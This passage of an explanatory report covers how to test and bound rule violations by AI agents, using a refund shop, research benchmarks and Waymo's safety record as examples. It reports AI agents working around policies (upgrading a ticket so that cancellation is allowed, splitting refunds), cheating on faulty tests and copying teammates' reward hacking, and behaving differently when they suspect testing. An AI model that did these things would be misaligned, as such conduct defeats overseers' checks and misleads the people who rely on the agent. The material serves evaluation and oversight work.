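The proof covers only payments, and the shop can still lose money through gift vouchers, price cuts and free replacements, unless these go through the same check and count toward the same total.

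Agents that can write and run code are harder to contain. Kaptein and colleagues warn that such an agent could call a payment service directly or start another program that the check doesn't monitor. A script may also perform many actions in a single step. They describe the idea that the check intercepts every action as an assumption about the system's architecture, and nobody has proved it. In practice, the shop would have to run the agent's code in a closed environment and keep the payment password out of the agent's reach.

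The paper's example of a working system comes from Kyvvu, a company where two of the three authors work. In that system, agents call the policy engine before each step, so a buyer should ask here too what stops an agent from acting without that call.

Live runs can reveal ways around a guard that nobody thought to list. A live agent that can't make a refund may try a voucher instead, which would show the shop that its check is in the wrong place. The shop couldn't learn this from a recording made before the voucher tool existed.

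### The rule has to mean what the company meant

He and colleagues spent a few hours per benchmark turning policies into rules, 98 in total. While auditing their results, they found that some rules misstated the policy and others were missing. They corrected these errors but don't say how many there were. Before the corrections, the monitor would have enforced the wrong rules as reliably as the right ones.

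An example from He and colleagues shows how hard it is to get a rule right. The airline allows cancellation in a few cases, including when the ticket is business class. In a run without a guard, GPT-5.4 mini upgraded a customer's reservation to business class and then canceled it. The benchmark gave the run full marks, but He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit.

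Their cancellation rules would have blocked that run, because the agent never checked whether the customer had already flown and had last looked up the reservation before the upgrade. But neither rule would stop an agent that upgrades the ticket, looks up the reservation again, confirms that no flights have been flown and then cancels. The new lookup would show business class, as the rule requires, so this sequence, like the split refund, would pass the check at every step while defeating its purpose.

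Some rules require an action instead of forbidding one. On the file tasks, an agent that writes a file must read it back to check it. Blocking actions can't make an agent do that, so Soteria plans the step in advance and checks for unfinished duties at the end of the task. Similarly, if the refund shop promises every customer an answer within a day, a check on payments can't ensure that customers get one.

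Even a correct rule may fail when it is moved to another system. He and colleagues translated their rules into the format of AgentSpec, which also enforces rules in code, but about 9% of the tasks run with AgentSpec still contained a violation, possibly because its simpler format can't express all of the rules.

### The check has to see the facts

A rule can be correct and still give the wrong answer because a fact never reached it. This is a particular risk when a company divides the work among several agents. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested it on simulated bank cases, in which an agent has to find out who a customer is and escalate suspicious cases. They compared three designs:

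- One agent handles the whole case.
- Three agents work in sequence, and each sees only the summary written by the one before.
- A coordinator assigns work to other agents and sees only their reports.

The table shows how many discovered facts were lost in cases where several agents shared the work and a relevant fact had to pass through two handoffs.

| Design | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
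| One agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Three agents in sequence | 9 of 16 | 1 of 30 |
| Coordinator with other agents | 22 of 26 | 1 of 18 |

The zeros in the first row are true by definition, since one agent has no handoffs. The stronger model lost very little information, so better models may largely solve this problem. The bank failed to escalate a risky case when a summary left out a company's hidden owner, and it escalated a harmless case when a summary left out evidence that a customer merely shared a name with a politician.

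The counts are small, and the scoring checks for exact wording, so it may count a reworded fact as lost. Only 8 of 596 runs completed the task, avoided serious violations and escalated correctly. The experiment therefore shows that facts are lost when passed between agents, but it gives little reason to think a single agent would have complied.

Suppose the refund shop uses one agent to talk to customers and another to make payments. A customer mentions that the card company has already returned $300 of the $740. If the first agent's summary leaves this out, the control's total is zero and it approves a $400 refund. Every decision in the transcript would look correct, because each was correct given the facts the control received.

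The control should therefore read earlier payments and approvals from the shop's own records instead of from an agent's summary. Li and Wang's test environment similarly keeps its own log of every tool call and which agent made it. Reading the records wouldn't help with the card company's $300, which appears only in the conversation until someone enters it.

The records also have to be up to date. In Kyvvu's system, the shared record can lag when many agents work at once, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the system may then miss violations. If two agents each request $400 on the same order at the same moment, the checks may both use a total of zero and let the payments through. The shop can prevent this by locking the order until the first payment is complete. It would have to test the lock with two simultaneous requests, which a transcript of one agent handling one customer doesn't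 contain.

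## How many live runs it takes: a health-insurance trial and driverless cars

When software can't guarantee that an agent will follow a rule, a buyer has to rely on counts from live runs, and small counts can mislead. *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) tested a governance framework with live models on simulated health-insurance cases. On one type of case, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 24% of the tasks without the framework and 40% with it, a large difference but one based on only 25 tasks.

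### Ten successes instead of six

The tasks come from CHI-Bench, a benchmark of administrative work in health care. In prior authorization, a doctor's office asks an insurer to approve a treatment before the patient gets it. The agent works through the case with 87 tools in 20 simulated applications, and it passes only if the final state of the system meets every required check.

The framework was a written procedure, about 5,200 characters long, that the agent read before each task. Opus 4.8 passed 6 of the 25 tasks without the procedure (95% confidence interval 12–43%) and 10 with it (23–59%). Nothing else changed between the two sets of runs.

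If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the 95% interval for the difference extends from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 39. The results are therefore consistent with a procedure that more than doubles the success rate and with one that has no effect. A tester would need about 130 tasks in each of two independent groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 24% to 40%. With 25 in each, the chance is about 20%.

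Johnson and Naimi did better than that by running the same 25 tasks both ways. Pairing removes the risk that one group happened to get easier tasks. It also means that only the tasks whose result changed are informative. If the procedure had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. A net gain of four tasks could come about in several ways:

| Changed from fail to pass | Changed from pass to fail | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the procedure did nothing |
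|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 22% |
| 7 | 3 | 34% |

Even the most favorable split misses the usual 5% standard. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code, came closer. With the procedure, each passed five tasks it had failed without it, and neither failed a task it had passed before. If the procedure had no effect, the chance that all five changes would be improvements is about 3%, or 6% if the tester would also have reported five losses.

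Johnson and Naimi tried the procedure on further models, and the full set of prior-authorization results is less impressive than the first three rows:

| Model | Passed without the procedure | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 32% |
| Kimi 2.7-code | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 16% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 24% | 16% |

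They conclude that the benefit depends on the model. That may be true, but one decline was a single task and the other was two tasks, so chance could easily explain both.

Each task ran only once per condition. When Johnson and Naimi reran five borderline tasks, two results changed. In a second run of the Opus comparison, the agent with the procedure scored 32% instead of 40%, though the gain was again 16 points. The matching gain is reassuring about these 25 tasks but is little evidence about others.

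In an even smaller test, on six care-management tasks, the procedure raised Opus 4.8's successes from two to four. In a larger test with GPT-5.6-sol, successes fell from six to two out of 24. Johnson and Naimi now call the first result "small-sample optimism".

The trial measured task success, which is different from compliance. An agent can fail a prior-authorization task by entering the wrong billing code without breaking any rule about what it may do. It can also pass more tasks while breaking rules as often as before, as GPT-5.5 did on τ-bench. The procedure only gave the agent instructions. Johnson and Naimi didn't test the parts of their framework that enforce rules in code or require human approval, so the results aren't evidence for or against those controls.

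The procedure's wording even made the agent more likely to submit a request by mistake when a tool recommended submitting it but the file contained a reason not to. It told the agent to bring each case to its correct final status and never to leave a decision blank. Johnson and Naimi rewrote that paragraph of the procedure so that denying, holding and escalating a case also counted as finishing it. The agent's score then rose from 0 to 1 on the task that had most resisted their earlier fixes.

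### The most that a clean record can show

The buyer of the refund agent wants to know how often the agent might still break the rule in use if it never did so in testing. This is a simpler question than whether one version beats another.

As before, the chance that n independent live runs are all clean is (1 − v)ⁿ, where v is the violation rate. As v rises, this chance falls, and at some point a clean record becomes too unlikely to believe. With the usual cutoff of 5%, the highest violation rate that remains plausible is the one for which:

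(1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05, and so v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column applies it to a shop that handles 1,000 requests a day.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible violation rate | Violations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950 |
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
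| 10,000 | 0.03% | one every three days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | one every ten days |

A vendor therefore needs about 30,000 clean runs to show that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000. That rate is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower, but the vendor would need more runs to show it.

A test with one violation is still useful, but it takes more runs to establish the same bound. With one violation the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. According to the caption for the refund agent's video, there were six violations in 400 runs, which puts the highest plausible rate at about 3%, the same as for 100 runs with no violations. A buyer who preferred the vendor with no violations in 100 runs would have no better guarantee, and would have no violations to study.

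The 5% cutoff also means that a control that breaks the rule exactly as often as the bound allows will still produce a clean record one time in 20. If 20 vendors with equally bad controls each run the test, at least one will probably pass.

### Recorded drives and real driving

Developers of driverless cars have worked on this problem for much longer than developers of AI agents. They have scores on recorded drives, results from closed-loop simulations, and hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, so they can check how well the recorded-drive scores predict the simulation results, and how well both predict performance on the road.

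In a test on recorded drives, the tester gives a model the car's camera footage and compares the steering angle it chooses with the original driver's. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models and scored them this way. They then let the models drive in a simulated town and counted how often they reached their destination. In the standard setup, the correlation between steering error and driving success had a strength of only 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

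Two of the models had similar steering errors on the recordings. One completed most of its trips, and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake in a turn barely affects the average error over hours of driving, but it is enough to crash the car.

In a recording, the model's mistakes also don't affect what it sees next. Whatever steering angle it chooses, the next image shows the road from the original driver's position. In live driving, a small error moves the car and changes the next image, and the model has to recover from a position that may not appear anywhere in the recordings. Similarly, if a guard blocks an action that went through in an agent's original run, the log doesn't show what would have happened after the block.

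The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added images from side-facing cameras, which resemble what a car would see if it had drifted off course. The refund shop could improve its fixed tests in the same way by including conversations in which something has already gone wrong. But *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025), which covered longer and more complicated routes, found an even weaker relationship than earlier studies had.

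The relationship can also be negative. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared programs that plan a car's path, using nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The first nuPlan score measures how closely a planned path matches the human driver's. The other two measure how well the planner drives in simulation, one among cars that repeat their recorded movements and the other among cars that react. All scores run from 0 to 100.

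| Planner | Match with the recorded drive | Driving among replayed cars | Driving among reacting cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor (PDM-Open) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Simple rules from over 20 years earlier (IDM) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Improved rules (PDM-Closed) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Improved rules with learned additions (PDM-Hybrid) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's own recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

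A buyer who chose between the first two planners by their match with the recordings would pick the one that drives worse. The hybrid planner shows how easy it is to raise that score without improving the driving. It takes the path from the improved rules and changes only the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulator steers the car by the first two seconds of the path, so the car drives as before, but the match with the recordings doubles from 42 to 84.

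The last row is the closest parallel to a recorded demonstration. The human's recorded path matches itself perfectly, but it scores only 80 among cars that react and so no longer behave as they did in the recording.

In nuPlan's simulated traffic, the reacting cars follow nearly the same simple rules as the IDM planner. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a paper on the benchmark, warns that this may give such planners an unfair advantage. A shop that tests its refund agent on simulated customers runs a similar risk if the same model runs both the agent and the customers.

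### 271 million miles

Driving on real roads avoids that problem, but measuring how often rare accidents happen takes an enormous number of miles. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the zero-failure bound to deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse.

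Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven about that far. Its own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

The second figure is based on very few crashes, since the published differences imply about three serious crashes for Waymo, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers. Chance can't explain so large a gap. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would normally produce nine such crashes, that would still be about 85% fewer than human drivers. Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare them.

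An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. The study counted crashes serious enough for a police report. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 of them in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's figure of 82%, but the IIHS study also counts crashes in which nobody was hurt.

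Waymo counts every mile and publishes its crash data, so outsiders can recalculate the results. No AI agent in the earlier sections has evidence of this quality.

### Three cars in one closure

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars' freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

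Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over similar incidents, and in June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It made changes and began resuming the rides in late July. According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV concluded that those changes hadn't worked.

None of this contradicts Waymo's crash figures, which cover only surface streets because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. The figures also count only crashes and injuries, and Waymo says the closure incident involved neither. A car can enter a work zone many times without affecting the crash rate until it hits someone. The refund shop could miss a problem in the same way if it counted only refunds that lost money, because an unapproved refund to an honest customer may cost it nothing.

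The analysis also combines miles from different versions of the software, although a buyer gets only the version running today. Waymo argues that splitting the data would leave too few miles for each version, and that recent miles make up a growing share. Both points are fair, but Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles.

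### When runs aren't independent

The zero-failure bound assumes that runs fail independently, but sometimes they don't. The three cars in Burlingame presumably ran much the same software and met the same cones and signs, so whatever caused the first to enter the closure by mistake was likely to affect the others. If each car had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making that mistake, all three would make it one time in a billion.

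Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. Suppose that n runs fall into groups of m, and that ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same group. The test is then worth about as much as a smaller number of independent runs:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a vendor tests the refund agent on 50 requests, 20 times each, and all 1,000 runs are clean:

| Correlation between runs of the same request | Effective number of runs | Highest plausible violation rate |
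|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

The vendor can't tell from a clean record which row applies, because every run has the same result. It has to estimate the correlation from an earlier version that broke the rule, or avoid the question by running each request only once. But some shared causes affect all 1,000 runs. If the test database has no orders with two separate payments, no number of requests will show how the agent handles them.

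Agents can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated.

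Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Suppose a vendor tests such agents one at a time and then deploys a team of 16. If each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, about one would typically cheat, and the chance that all 16 would cheat is far below one in a trillion. But there is a 69% chance that at least one agent cheats, and if the system accepts and records that cheat, nearly every agent that reads the record may cheat too. Testing the agents one at a time could therefore underestimate how much the team will cheat, even if it measured each agent's behavior correctly.

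Rejecting cheats didn't reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In networks of 256 agents where no work was labeled, the share of cheaters reached 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they warned others about the faulty test. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for the others.

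These experiments don't show how often such a chain would start in ordinary work, since Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks were all programming problems, so nobody knows yet whether refund agents would copy one another's split payments.

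Still, a company whose agents share notes on past cases should test them with those notes. It could also limit the risk by starting each case in a new conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of Vaid's agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated.

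### When the test no longer matches the job

A bound from past runs applies only while the agent and its work stay the same. The most obvious change is a model update. A shop with 1,000 requests a day needs a month without violations to show that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the vendor changes the model every month, the shop will finish collecting evidence about each version just as the next one replaces it.

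Small changes to the instructions can matter as much as a new model. In Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading a sentence that said code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Someone who adds a line to the refund agent's prompt to make it more helpful could invalidate thousands of test runs without realizing it.

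Customers' wording changes too. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gave agents tasks such as booking travel and processing returns, then reworded the instructions, added irrelevant details and had users correct themselves partway through. The success rate of agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. The model is old and the test had only 20 tasks with two runs per setting, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current agents. But a shop can easily run the same check on its own customers' requests.

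Attackers require a separate test because they don't come from the tested mix of customers. If 30,000 ordinary requests produce no violations, the bound of 1 in 10,000 still doesn't apply to someone who spends a weekend looking for a message that makes the agent pay, because that person will try messages that ordinary customers didn't. A vendor should have skilled people attack the agent and should report how many attempts they made.

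Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so their behavior in a test may differ from their behavior with real customers.

### An evidence plan for the refund agent

Suppose the shop will tolerate one violation in 1,000 requests, or about one a day. The vendor could collect the evidence in eight steps:

1. Write down the rule and the tolerated rate before the test. The rule should cover the total that a customer receives without approval, including vouchers and split refunds, so that nobody can redefine a violation afterward.
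2. Freeze the configuration. The vendor records the versions of the model, prompt, tools and control, along with the sampling settings, and changes none of them until the test is over.
3. Draw requests at random from the shop's recent work, leaving out any that the vendor used to develop the agent. Expensive orders, angry customers and deliberate attacks each need a further set of their own, with results reported separately, because a random sample will contain few of them.
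4. Run every request live, with and without the control, on working copies of the shop's systems. If the agent makes 90 unapproved payments without the control and none with it, the control has done something. If it makes none either way, the test shows that the agent behaved well but hardly tests the control.
5. Publish all the runs, including the ones that failed for technical reasons, and report how many customers got the refunds they were owed.
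6. Record the size of each violation, and set a separate limit for large losses.
7. Release the agent in stages. At first, an employee approves every refund. Then the agent handles small orders alone, and later larger ones.
8. Test again after any change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the control.

The vendor also has to fix the number of runs in advance. Passing any of these three tests would show that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000. The last column gives the chance that a good control, with a true rate of 1 in 5,000, would pass.

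| Violations allowed | Runs needed | Chance that the good control passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |

The shortest test would reject this control almost half the time, even though the control is five times better than the shop requires. A vendor confident in its product should therefore prefer the longest test. The vendor can't start with the shortest test and switch after seeing a violation, because a bad control would then get several chances to pass.

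When software enforces a rule on every payment, as it does with the running total, the shop needs live runs only to look for ways around the check and to see whether the agent still does its job.

After release, the shop should compare each day's payments with its approval records, since the agent's own account may be wrong. It also needs to decide in advance when to pause the agent. If the true rate is one violation a day, a day with five or more will occur only about once in nine months. If the rate jumps to ten a day, the first day has a 97% chance of at least five. Pausing the agent at five would therefore catch a serious change quickly without many false alarms. A single very large unapproved payment should also pause it immediately.

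Waymo's response to the freeway ban resembles a return to an earlier stage of such a plan, because it still tests its cars on freeways but with trained specialists behind the wheel. To resume driverless rides there, it has to satisfy the DMV that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This broad requirement is wiser than one covering only the closure in Burlingame, which the changes Waymo made after May failed to prevent. But the conditions Potter describes don't include a tolerated failure rate or a number of test miles. If the refund agent splits a payment after its release, the shop should ask the vendor for a new test on every kind of request that could lead to an unapproved payment, and for a limit that the new violation rate has to stay below.
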